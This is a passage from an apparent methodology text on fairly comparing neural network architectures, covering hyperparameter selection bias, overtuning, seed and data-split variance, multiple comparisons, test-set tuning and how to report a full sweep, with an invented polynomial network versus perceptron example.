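This plan covers fewer settings than the full grid. The polynomial network has 80 combinations of depth, width and degree, and 60 random draws miss about 38 of them. The perceptron has only 20 combinations, and about one goes untested. The researcher can make a firm claim about the six matched sizes at degree 3, but has only scattered single runs elsewhere. If the polynomial network wins at all six, a critic can still ask about degree 5 at width 16. Repeating the whole plan on four datasets would take about 171 GPU-hours, little more than a third of what the full grid takes on one.

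## Selecting a winner and checking that it is real

The configuration with the highest validation score is the natural choice for each architecture, but that score usually overstates how good the configuration is. Scores also depend on the seed and the particular validation examples, and chance variation in these probably raised the top score. A wider sweep makes the result depend less on one choice of depth or learning rate, but it also makes a high score by chance more likely.

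How much of the winner's score is luck depends on how much the configurations really differ. Suppose their true accuracies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and luck adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. If c is the best-of-k constant (2.51 for 100 trials), the winner's score lies above the average by

$$c\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{c\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{real}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{c\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

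In the invented comparison, scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Measuring an accuracy p on n validation examples adds a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.6 points for 2,000 examples at 92%. Together they make σ about 0.8 points.

| Trials | Real gain, τ = 1 | Luck, τ = 1 | Real gain, τ = 0.3 | Luck, τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
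| 25 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

The columns for τ = 0.3 describe a search confined to settings that are all nearly as good as each other. There, almost everything the winner seems to gain is luck. (The table somewhat overstates the luck in the choice itself, because an easy validation set raises every score together.)

Equal numbers of trials don't always cancel this bias, because the architecture with the noisier scores gets the bigger boost.

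### Choose, rerun, then test

A safe order of work keeps the lucky scores out of the final comparison:

1. Pick a few finalists from each architecture by validation score.
2. Retrain every finalist with the same number of fresh seeds, and choose one per architecture by its average validation score. Leave the original score out of the average, because the researcher picked the finalist for having a high one.
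3. Score the two chosen configurations on the test set once, and report the result whatever it is.

Here is the second step on the invented comparison, with two finalists per architecture. The scores are validation accuracies in percent:

| Finalist | Score in the sweep | Five fresh runs | Average of fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial A | 93.1 | 92.8, 91.7, 92.0, 92.6, 92.4 | 92.3 |
| Polynomial B | 92.8 | 93.0, 91.9, 92.8, 92.7, 92.1 | 92.5 |
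| Perceptron A | 92.1 | 92.3, 91.4, 92.5, 91.6, 92.2 | 92.0 |
| Perceptron B | 92.0 | 91.6, 92.5, 92.4, 92.7, 91.8 | 92.2 |

In the sweep, the best polynomial network led the best perceptron by one point. In the reruns, the lead was only 0.3 points, and the best configuration of each architecture changed. The standard error of that lead is also 0.3 points, so five runs each are too few to rule out that the two architectures are equally good.

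Choosing the better of two averages adds a little selection bias, so the test set is still necessary. Suppose the lead on the test set is 0.2 points. A disappointed researcher might try polynomial A on the test set as well, but that would make it a second validation set, and its best score would be biased too.

The test data must also play no part in choices that people don't think of as tuning. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that researchers often experiment informally with ways of preparing the data, such as how to fill in missing values. This is tuning by hand, and the performance estimate may be too optimistic if nobody reports or accounts for it. In the invented comparison, a researcher might try three ways of scaling the inputs and keep the one that stops the polynomials' values from becoming too large. The researcher should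 run those trials on validation data and try the same three scalings with the perceptron.

### When more tuning makes the choice worse

Inflated scores would be harmless if the search still picked the best configuration. Sometimes it drops a good configuration for a worse one that got a luckier validation score. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and define it exactly. Let λ*ₜ be the configuration with the best validation score after t trials, and let test(λ) be the true error of configuration λ on new data. Then

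$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

This is the difference between the current leader's true error and the lowest true error of any leader so far. Relative overtuning divides it by the largest improvement the search had achieved over its starting point:

$$\text{relative overtuning}_t = \frac{\text{overtuning}_t}{\text{test}(\lambda^*_1) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})}$$

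For example, say a search has three leaders in turn:

| Trial at which it took the lead | 1 | 8 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation error | 10.1% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| True error | 10.0% | 8.2% | 8.6% |

The overtuning at trial 40 is 8.6 − 8.2 = 0.4 points, and the relative overtuning is 0.4/1.8 = 0.22, which means the search has lost 22% of its progress. Relative overtuning above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first configuration tried.

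Overtuning is different from a gap between validation and test scores. If every configuration scored two points too high on the validation data, the gap would be two points, but the search would still pick the best one.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, including Klein and Hutter's grid of small perceptrons. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10% had relative overtuning above 1, which Schneider and colleagues call severe. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1), because dividing by such a small gain is unstable.

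Overtuning varied a lot across the seven collections. Klein and Hutter's grid showed almost none, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and over 15% had severe overtuning. The true error is unknown in practice, so Schneider and colleagues estimated it on separate test data. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, so the measured overtuning is probably somewhat too high.

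To find the causes, they fitted statistical models to 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, covering four learning methods and ten datasets:

- Longer searches had higher odds of overtuning, but the increase levelled off before the end.
- With 5,000 examples instead of 500, the odds were 47% lower.
- A perceptron with narrowing layers had 3.3 times the odds of a simple linear model. Two architectures tuned in the same way can therefore suffer unequally.
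- Repeated cross-validation cut the odds by 38% compared with a single validation set. This method divides the data into five parts, trains five networks that each leave out a different part, and averages their scores on the parts they left out. It does this for five different divisions in total and averages the results.

Cross-validation on this scale means training 25 networks per configuration, or 2,500 for a search of 100 configurations. Retraining ten finalists five times each adds only 50 networks to the original 100. Rerunning the finalists is more practical when networks are slow to train, although it can't identify a good configuration that wasn't among the ten.

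Other remedies had mixed results. Bayesian optimisation made overtuning slightly more common but less severe than random search did. Stopping the search early helped only a little. Drawing a new data split for every configuration helped when there was a single validation set and the measure was ROC AUC (how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones), but slightly increased overtuning on average over all conditions. Schneider and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which choosing the final configuration on an extra held-out set made results worse, because it left less data for the search.

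### Fresh seeds cover only part of the luck

Retraining with new seeds averages out the effect of the seed. It doesn't reduce the effect of which examples happened to end up in the validation and test sets, which may be larger.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured sources of randomness on five tasks: two with images, two with text and one in biology. They varied one source at a time, 200 times each, and held the others fixed. Redrawing the data caused the most variation. The random starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order in which the network sees the examples. They also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches of 200 trials with each of several search methods. On average, the hyperparameters chosen by the search added about as much variance as the starting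 weights.

Ideally, every repeat would therefore use a new data split, new seeds and a completely new hyperparameter search. With k repeats and T trials per search, that takes k × T training runs. Most researchers instead search once and retrain the winner k times, which takes k + T. The shortcut has a cost, because all k repeats share whatever luck went into that one search. If V is the variance of a single repeat and ρ the correlation between repeats, the variance of their average is

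$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

As k grows, the variance of the mean approaches ρV, not zero. With ρ = 0.5, averaging 100 repeats reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

Bouthillier and colleagues found something close to this for the most common practice, changing only the starting weights. Even on the task where it worked best, 100 such runs were about as precise as two ideal repeats. When they also changed the data split, the data order and every other random choice in training, 100 runs were as precise as 2 to 100 ideal repeats, depending on the task. Changing these extra choices took no more computing. A hundred repeats with a single search took 21 hours, while a hundred repeats with a new search each time took 1,070 hours.

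The researcher with the polynomial network should therefore redraw the data split for every rerun where the dataset allows it, and use the same splits for the perceptron. If the task has a fixed official test set, the reruns can still redraw the training and validation data, but the results will still depend on which examples happen to be in that test set.

### How often does one architecture beat the other?

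Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a different way of deciding who won. Instead of comparing averages, they estimate the probability that architecture A outperforms B in a single run:

$$P(A > B) = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which A scores higher}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Each pair contains one run of each architecture on the same data split. A value of 0.5 means the two perform equally well. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest 0.75 as the threshold for a difference that matters. If both architectures' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, 0.75 corresponds to an average lead of about one standard deviation.

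The estimate needs a confidence interval, which the researcher can get by bootstrapping. This means drawing the same number of pairs at random from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and recomputing the share of wins thousands of times. The middle 95% of those shares is the interval. Bouthillier and colleagues accept a win if the lower end is above 0.5 (so chance is an unlikely explanation) and the upper end is above 0.75 (so the difference could be large enough to matter). For the invented comparison, possible outcomes include:

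| Polynomial network's wins | Estimate | 95% interval, roughly | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.40 to 1.00 | Can't rule out chance |
| 21 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.87 | Accept the win |
| 63 of 100 | 0.63 | 0.53 to 0.72 | Real, but probably too small to matter |

The second condition is lenient. An interval from 0.53 to 0.87 passes, even though the polynomial network may win barely more than half the time. A cautious researcher would report the interval along with the verdict.

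Bouthillier and colleagues compared this rule with common practice in simulations based on the variances they had measured. Comparing one run of each architecture produced a false win about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the differences that mattered. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a lead as large as a typical published improvement produced under 5% false wins but missed about 90% of those differences. Their rule produced about 5% false wins and missed about 30%. Averaging missed so many because its threshold was fixed, regardless of how noisy the scores were. A standard significance test that adjusts the threshold to the noise would do better.

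The usual minimum is about 30 runs per architecture. It comes from a sample-size formula by the statistician Gottfried Noether. To limit false wins and missed wins to 5% each, the number of runs per architecture has to be about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.645)^2}{6\,(P - 0.5)^2}$$

where P is the true probability that A outperforms B. For P = 0.75 this gives 29. Smaller differences require many more runs, and P = 0.6 takes about 180.

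The lead of 0.3 points left after the reruns, with a spread of 0.5 points between runs, corresponds to P = 0.66, and establishing it would take about 67 runs of each architecture. If the two finalists are a polynomial network of width 64 and a perceptron of width 128, those runs would take 23 GPU-hours by the earlier invented timings, more than half the compute of the entire lower-compute plan. The researcher may reasonably decide that a lead this small isn't worth establishing, and report that the two architectures performed about equally well.

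### Many comparisons at once

Researchers who run a sweep are also tempted to compare the architectures at every size. With 20 combinations of depth and width, each tested at the usual 5% significance level, two equally good architectures will differ "significantly" at one combination on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

In *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to plan laboratory experiments that pick out the few factors that matter. To check how sensitive the network was to its training settings, they changed one setting at a time and compared 25 variants with the same baseline. The baseline scored 0.276 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, and the variants scored between 0.254 and 0.315. Three variants were significantly better than the baseline, and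 none was significantly worse.

Lejeune Herman and colleagues attributed three apparent improvements among their 25 variants to chance, because the baseline's results ranged from 0.224 to 0.362 across seeds, a wider range than all 25 variants covered. With 25 independent comparisons at the 5% level, one would expect 1.25 false alarms, and three or more would occur about 13% of the time.

The comparisons weren't independent, however, because all 25 used the same baseline runs. If those runs happened to score low, every variant would look better. The results show signs of this, as 20 of the 25 variants beat the baseline, and their average was 0.293. The shared baseline means that the 13% understates the chance of several false alarms in the same direction. The same thing could happen in an architecture sweep if the researcher compared many polynomial networks with one perceptron that had been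 trained only a few times.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 cells, each difference would have to be significant at 0.25% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, even when the comparisons are related, but it misses many real differences. Researchers can often do better by choosing one main comparison beforehand, such as the average gap over all 20 cells, and treating results in individual cells as leads to test. They can then retrain the most interesting cell with fresh seeds. A false alarm has about a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction.

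A significant result may also fail to repeat even when the difference is real. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, notes that ordinary significance testing can't directly give the probability that a significant result will replicate. If a lead only just reached significance and the true difference is exactly as large as the measured one, a repeat experiment of the same size has about a 50% chance of reaching significance again.

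### What happens when researchers tune on the test set

The safe order requires choosing the winner without the test set, but many researchers use the test set to choose. The official test labels for some popular benchmarks are secret, so people tune and report on the same public data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured how much damage this does in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*.

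They used five benchmarks with eight networks each, which makes 40 pairs of network and benchmark. MNIST-1D is a small artificial dataset, on which they trained perceptrons of different sizes. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs. RTE, MRPC and CoLA test language understanding, and for these they took transformers that others had already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on each task. For each pair they did the following 30 times:

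1. Draw a new split into training, validation and test data.
2. Draw 30 random configurations and train a network with each.
3. Choose one of the 30 by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compare the test accuracies of the two.

That comes to 36,000 trained networks (40 × 30 × 30) and about 8,000 GPU-hours. Because both choices come from the same 30 networks, the difference between them is due only to the data used for choosing.

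| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test set (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Networks that rise if only they use the test set | Networks that rise if all use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
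| CoLA | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Tuning on the test set inflated the average score of every network, but for 35 of the 40 pairs the inflation was smaller than ordinary variation between runs. One reason is that the same configuration often scored best on both the validation and test data. On CIFAR-10, the inflation was exactly zero in 48% of runs.

Tuning on the test set changed rankings more when only one network was tuned that way. When one network was tuned on the test set and its rivals on validation data, that network moved up in 18 of 40 cases. On RTE, for example, the language model BERT rose from 67.85% to 69.60% and passed two rivals that had beaten it. When all eight networks were tuned on the test set, the best network stayed first on all five benchmarks, and the full ranking stayed the same on three. On each of the other two, one pair of neighbours swapped places,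 and these pairs had been only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart.

So the unequal treatment caused most of the distortion in the rankings, much as an unequal tuning budget does. A polynomial network tuned on the test set has an unfair advantage over a perceptron tuned on validation data. If both were tuned on the test set with the same number of trials, both scores would be too high, but their order would probably stay the same unless they were very close.

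The apparent gain from choosing configurations on test data wasn't real. Fregonara and colleagues scored the CIFAR-10 configurations on 2,000 new photographs collected to resemble the originals. Those chosen on validation data averaged 86.16%, and those chosen on test data averaged 86.12%.

These reassuring results on rankings have several limits:

- The search was random, so no trial depended on earlier test scores. Bayesian optimisation, or a person who adjusts the settings after looking at each test score, could overfit the test set more.
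- Each search had only 30 trials. Fregonara and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 trials for one perceptron, on larger datasets, and the gain was still small compared with the variation between runs. That is one network on one benchmark.
- The CIFAR-10 networks were so far apart that even unfair tuning moved only one of them, so their stable ranking says little.
- The rankings use averages over 30 different data splits. Within a single run, tuning every network on the test set reversed between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs on average. A paper with one run on one fixed test set gets the less stable kind of ranking.
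- Every network had the same number of trials. If one architecture had 400 and its rival 100, the inflation would probably be unequal.

A single run is unreliable even without test-set tuning. On MNIST-1D, two runs that both used validation data disagreed on about five of the 28 pairs, more than twice as many as test-set tuning reversed within a run. Fregonara and colleagues don't recommend tuning on the test set, but they argue that researchers who do it should say so, and that comparing such results with each other can still be meaningful.

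### Is picking the best network misconduct?

Weng (2024), in *Misconduct in Post-Selections and Deep Learning*, objects to the selection itself. Weng argues that nearly all of deep learning rests on misconduct, because researchers train many networks and report only the luckiest. Weng accuses them of "cheating in the absence of a test", since they usually hold the so-called test data and can use it to choose a network, and of "hiding bad-looking data", since they leave out the scores of all the other networks. Weng wants authors to report at least the average error across all the networks they trained, including those with hand-tuned hyperparameters, along with the lowest error, the highest and the three quartiles.

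Weng illustrates the danger with a deliberately useless classifier that memorises the training examples and guesses labels for everything else. Its inventor keeps trying new guesses until one version gets every validation example right. The validation error is then zero, but the classifier has learned nothing that would help on new data. A validation score therefore proves little by itself if attempts are unlimited. Real sweeps make far fewer attempts than this trick needs. Guessing 100 labels correctly when there are ten classes takes about 10¹⁰⁰ attempts on average.

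Weng's stronger claim, the "Lost Luck theorem", is that the network with the best validation score has the same expected error on future data as any other network in the sweep, so the average error of all the networks is the best prediction of its error. Weng starts from the fact that this average is the best single estimate for a network picked at random. Weng then treats all the trained networks as equally likely draws, arguing that the best hyperparameters depend on random data.

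The last step doesn't follow, because a network's validation score is evidence of how good the network is. If the polynomial network fails at a learning rate of 0.1 and reaches 92% at 0.0003, nobody should expect the two settings to do equally well on new data. The conclusion would hold only if validation and test scores were uncorrelated. In the experiments by Bajgar and colleagues, that correlation was weak when only the seed varied but strong when the hyperparameters varied too. Weng is therefore nearly right about picking the best of many seeds, but mostly wrong about picking the best learning rate.

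The average over a whole sweep is also a poor summary of an architecture, because it depends on the hyperparameter ranges. Adding a few learning rates at which training fails would lower the polynomial network's average without making the architecture worse. An average over fresh runs of the chosen configuration doesn't have this problem.

Selecting the best network is a normal part of building one, and it is legitimate if the researcher discloses it and tests the winner on data that played no part in the choice. Weng's paper supports much of this reply, since it calls for a separate test set, ideally held by an independent body, to evaluate the luckiest network. The remaining objection is that the other scores should be published too. A separate test shows how well the chosen network performs, but without those scores readers can't tell whether it was the best of 5 attempts or 500, or whether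 its rival had as many.

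## Reporting the whole sweep and stating how robust the result is

A sweep gives the researcher more results to choose from, so hiding some of them can do more damage than in a simple comparison. Suppose the two invented architectures are equally good, and the researcher trains both once at each combination of 4 depths and 5 widths. With the earlier spread of 0.5 points between seeds, the gap in each of the 20 cells varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.71. On average, the cell that most favours the polynomial network shows a lead of about 1.3 points, so a researcher who publishes only that cell reports a false win. Publishing only the most favourable depth still gives an average lead of about 0.3 points over the five widths, and it looks like a proper sweep. Readers need all 20 cells to calculate the overall average, which is usually close to zero.

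### What to publish

| Item | Entry for the invented comparison |
|---|---|
| Ranges, and how the researcher chose them | Learning rates from 0.003 to 0.3 for the perceptron and 0.00003 to 0.003 for the polynomial network, each set by a pilot of 11 rates |
| Every trial | A file with one row per run: configuration, seed, validation score, running time, and the reason for any failure |
| Tuning budget of each architecture | 149 perceptron runs and 133 polynomial runs, plus the pilots |
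| Seeds | The seed of every run, and of the program that drew the random configurations |
| Compute | GPU model, 42.7 GPU-hours for the runs in the paper, and the hours spent on pilots and abandoned runs |
| Selection rule | Highest average validation score over five fresh seeds, then one use of the test set |
| Code | Training, tuning and data-splitting code for both architectures |

Most of these items appear in published guidance. The checklist in *Show Your Work* includes the bounds of each hyperparameter, the number of trials, the search method and the criterion for choosing among the results. *The NAS Best Practices Checklist* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2021) adds the time and resources that tuning required. The minimum standard in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) is to state the tuning procedure and apply it to the baselines as well. Readers need the selection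 criterion to check that the researcher tuned neither architecture on test data.

Failed runs are easy to leave out because a collapsed network has no useful score to plot, but they can change the average a lot. In the earlier table of seven learning rates, the polynomial network failed at three. Its four successful runs average 89.6%. If each failure counts as 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes, the average over all seven is 55.5%. Someone who picks one of those learning rates at random should expect 55.5% on average, not 89.6%.

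Researchers who have a good reason to exclude runs should publish the exclusion rule and the number of runs excluded. In a study of batch size in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) excluded 124 of 224 trials from the main analysis because 9 failed to converge and another 115 never reached 99% accuracy on the training data. Their conclusion therefore covers only networks that fit their training data well, and readers can see this because the paper reports the exclusions.

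### Expected validation performance

A file of several hundred scores is hard to take in. *Show Your Work* proposes summarising it as a curve of expected validation performance, which shows the best validation score to expect after one random trial, two trials, and so on. Researchers can calculate the curve from scores they already have.

Sort the B scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B. The estimate for the best of n trials is

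$$\hat{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

Here (i/B)ⁿ is the probability that n random draws from the observed scores all come from the lowest i. Subtracting ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ gives the probability that vᵢ is the best of the n.

Suppose five random trials of the polynomial network score 80, 86, 90, 92 and 93%, and five of the perceptron score 88, 89, 90, 91 and 92%. For n = 2, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the polynomial network's estimate is

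$$\frac{1 \times 80 + 3 \times 86 + 5 \times 90 + 7 \times 92 + 9 \times 93}{25} = 90.76$$

The full curves are:

| Trials | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 90.00% | 90.80% | 91.20% | 91.43% | 91.58% |
| Polynomial network | 88.20% | 90.76% | 91.75% | 92.22% | 92.47% |

The perceptron is the better choice if you can run only one trial, but the polynomial network is better if you can run three. A paper that reported only the best scores, 93% and 92%, would not show this.

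Curves from real experiments also cross. *Show Your Work* compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a convolutional network at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, using 50 random trials of each. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy for up to about 10 trials, and the network did beyond that. Comparing them at equal numbers of trials favors the network, because each of its trials took 39 seconds, compared with 1.56 seconds for logistic regression. In the time it took to run 10 trials of the network, 250 trials of logistic regression could be run.

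The curve can also show roughly how much tuning an earlier paper left unreported. For BiDAF, a network that answers questions about a text, the expected score reached the published score only after 55 random trials, or 18 GPU-days. The BiDAF paper reported no search. Its inventors may have relied on good intuition instead of many trials, but somebody applying BiDAF to a new dataset would need one or the other.

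The formula requires independent random trials, so it doesn't apply to Bayesian optimisation. For a complete grid, it describes only what random picks from that grid would achieve. It also can't predict the best score beyond B trials. The curve depends on the search ranges, and it leaves out any pilot trials the researcher used to set them.

### The dispute over the estimate

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average for any n above 1. The cause is that the formula draws scores with replacement, so the same trial can come up twice. With five scores and five draws, there is a 33% chance of never drawing the best one. Tang and colleagues' unbiased alternative draws without replacement. (It is the formula given earlier for cutting a sweep of 400 trials down to 100.)

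The choice of estimator can change which model wins. On the five invented scores, with a budget of two trials, the original formula puts the perceptron ahead by 0.04 points, while the unbiased one puts the polynomial network ahead, 91.4 to 91.0. Tang and colleagues found a similar case in simulations based on real scores from a perceptron and an LSTM that classify news articles. With 25 trials of each model, the original estimate on average put the perceptron ahead for budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was actually better at those budgets. They also found that bootstrapped 95% confidence intervals for the best of 20 trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

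Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, who had proposed the original formula, responded a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They agreed that the formula is biased but pointed out that an estimate can also be wrong because it varies too much between samples. Of the three estimators they compared, the unbiased one varied most, and the two biased ones, including the original, led to fewer wrong conclusions about which model was better.

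Each side was right about the property it measured, but the sampling error common to both estimators mattered more. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, returned to the news-article scores and drew 25 trials of each network. The original formula put the LSTM ahead after 20 trials and the unbiased one after 13. When they drew another 25 trials of each, the LSTM never caught up under either formula. Neither curve showed that 25 trials were too few to settle the question.

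Lourie and colleagues therefore add a confidence band to the curve. They find plausible lower and upper limits for F(x), the probability that one trial scores x or less, and raise both to the power k to get limits for the best of k trials. For example, if F(92%) is between 0.85 and 0.97, the probability that the best of ten trials scores 92% or less is between 0.85¹⁰ = 0.20 and 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74, so the median best score could be above or below 92%. Unlike the bootstrap, this method gives bands that contain the whole true curve at exactly the stated rate, provided the trials are independent and the scores continuous.

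They suggest a tentative rule for comparing two architectures. The evidence is weak if one band excludes the other architecture's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap. Each condition must hold over a substantial part of the budget range. Applying the rule takes many trials, because putting an upper limit on the curve for the first k trials at 80% confidence requires about 6.25 × k trials. With 100 trials of the polynomial network, the limit would cover budgets only up to 16 trials.

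A later method, introduced in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), gets more information from the same trials by also assuming that the loss is roughly quadratic near its lowest point. It fits a formula based on this assumption to the best scores from a random search. The fit gives a tuning curve and an estimate of how many hyperparameters effectively matter. The formula may not apply if the search never came close to the optimum.

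### Three ways to say that the polynomial network won

Suppose the researcher publishes everything, and the polynomial network does better at these sizes, with each architecture at its own best learning rate:

| Width | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depths (out of 4) at which it wins | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Three summaries could all be true of this sweep:

- "The best polynomial network beats the best perceptron." This compares two networks out of 40. It could be true even if the polynomial network lost in 19 of the 20 cells. It is the right claim for someone who will tune carefully and use only the winner.
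- "The polynomial network wins in 80% of matched cells." This uses the whole grid, but it counts a lead of 0.05 points the same as a lead of three. It also depends on the matching rule, since at equal parameter counts each polynomial network would face a perceptron twice as wide.
- "The polynomial network wins at every width above 64." This gives a condition that a reader can use and that one contrary result would refute. It needs an upper limit too, because the sweep stopped at 256.

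The 80% also depends on the grid's range and spacing. If the grid had started at width 64, the same networks would have won in 11 of 12 cells, or 92%. If it had stopped at width 64, they would have won in 8 of 12, or 67%. Adding widths 4 and 8, with one win in eight cells, would lower the rate to 17 of 28, or 61%. Adding widths 96 and 192 between the existing ones would probably add eight wins and raise it to 86%. Because the win rate changes with the grid even when the networks stay the same, it means little unless the grid is reported with it.

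The 20 cells share a dataset, and usually a data split and a validation set too. If the validation examples happen to suit polynomials, they will help the polynomial network in every cell. Suppose the two architectures are equally good. If the cells were independent, the polynomial network would win 16 or more of them only 0.6% of the time. But if the gaps in any two cells have a correlation of 0.3, the earlier formula for correlated repeats shows that the average of the 20 cells is about as precise as the average of three independent ones. If the gaps are also normally distributed, the chance of 16 or more wins rises to about 15%. New data splits remove some of this correlation, and a second dataset is better still.

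A threshold such as "above 64" is also a problem because the researcher probably chose it after looking at the table. With five widths and four depths, noise alone will often produce some region where one architecture never does worse than the other. Training both architectures at a width that wasn't used to choose the threshold, such as 192, would test the claim with little extra compute.

The threshold might also come from tuning rather than width. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how often random settings for a language model came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for models with 134 million. At those rates, ten random trials have a 56% chance of finding at least one such setting for the small model and a 96% chance for the large one. So if every width gets the same number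 of trials, the narrow networks are the worst tuned, and the architecture that is more sensitive to its settings will seem to catch up as width grows.

The same paper includes a good model of a limited claim. Lourie and colleagues compared two places for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network at a steady scale. Pre-norm puts them before each block and post-norm after it. They disclose how many random configurations each design got:

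| Parameters | 4 million | 34 million | 134 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 511 | 512 | 128 |
| Pre-norm | 128 | 128 | 128 |

Pre-norm scaled better over these sizes. Post-norm had four times as many trials at two of the three sizes, so the unequal budgets can't explain why it lost. *Show Your Work* gives the general rule: if the architecture with the smaller budget wins, giving it more trials wouldn't change the conclusion, but if the one with the larger budget wins, the budget may be the reason. However, when Lourie and colleagues let the two fitted curves level off at different losses, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes larger than any they had trained. They prefer pre-norm but claim better scaling only for the range they tested.

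For the invented sweep, the researcher could print all 20 gaps and then state the claim with its limits. A specification curve shows many cells compactly. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes it as a plot that orders the estimates and shows the choices behind each one. If the polynomial network's losses all come from narrow networks, readers will see those losses bunched at one end. The paper also cites methods for testing many specifications at once while controlling false positives.

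### When the outcome is resistance to noise or shifted data

In machine learning, "robust" can also describe a network that keeps working when its inputs are noisy or come from a different source than its training data. A claim that the polynomial network is more robust in this sense needs the same care as a claim about accuracy, and testing it involves additional choices.

Resistance to noise can be measured by how much accuracy a network loses or by how accurate it remains. Suppose noise lowers the perceptron's accuracy from 92% to 84% and the polynomial network's from 90% to 83%. The polynomial network loses fewer points but is less accurate both with and without noise. Reporting all four numbers lets readers decide which comparison matters to them.

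Noise strength is another axis of the grid, and the range of levels tested can change the win rate. The polynomial network might perform well under weak noise but badly under strong noise, since high powers magnify large inputs. A researcher who tests five weak levels and one strong level would then report that the polynomial network wins in five cases out of six. These six results also come from the same trained networks, so they are even less independent than results from cells with different widths.

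Both architectures also need the same selection rule. If the researcher chooses the polynomial network's configuration by its score on noisy validation data and the perceptron's by its score on clean data, only the polynomial network has been tuned for noise. If the claim is about unfamiliar kinds of shift, the kinds used for selection can't also be used for the test.

### Multiverse analysis

Bell and colleagues offer a more systematic way to find out where a claim holds. They use multiverse analysis, which repeats the comparison under every reasonable combination of choices. The method comes from psychology, where Steegen and colleagues used it to re-examine a study of how relationship status and the menstrual cycle affect women's political preferences. They found that the result depended heavily on choices such as how to define "single".

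Machine learning experiments have too many possible configurations to train them all, so Bell and colleagues train networks at configurations spread evenly over the space and fit a surrogate model, a Gaussian process, to predict the other results. They then use its predictions to choose which configurations to train next, as in Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation looks for the highest score, but Bell and colleagues pick the configurations that would most reduce the total uncertainty over the whole space, and they continue until the conclusion is clear. The surrogate therefore also covers regions where results are poor, which is necessary to support a claim about "most settings".

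In one case study, Bell and colleagues revisited the dispute over Adam and SGD with momentum, in which experiments with the same VGG16 network and the same photographs had produced opposite results. They varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 1 and Adam's epsilon from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴, and measured the difference in test accuracy between the two optimizers. SGD did better over a large region of learning rates above about 0.001. Adam did better below that, and perhaps also at the highest rates, where the surrogate's estimates were less certain. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference, and epsilon for almost none. They conclude that the choice of optimizer may matter little once the learning rate is suitable.

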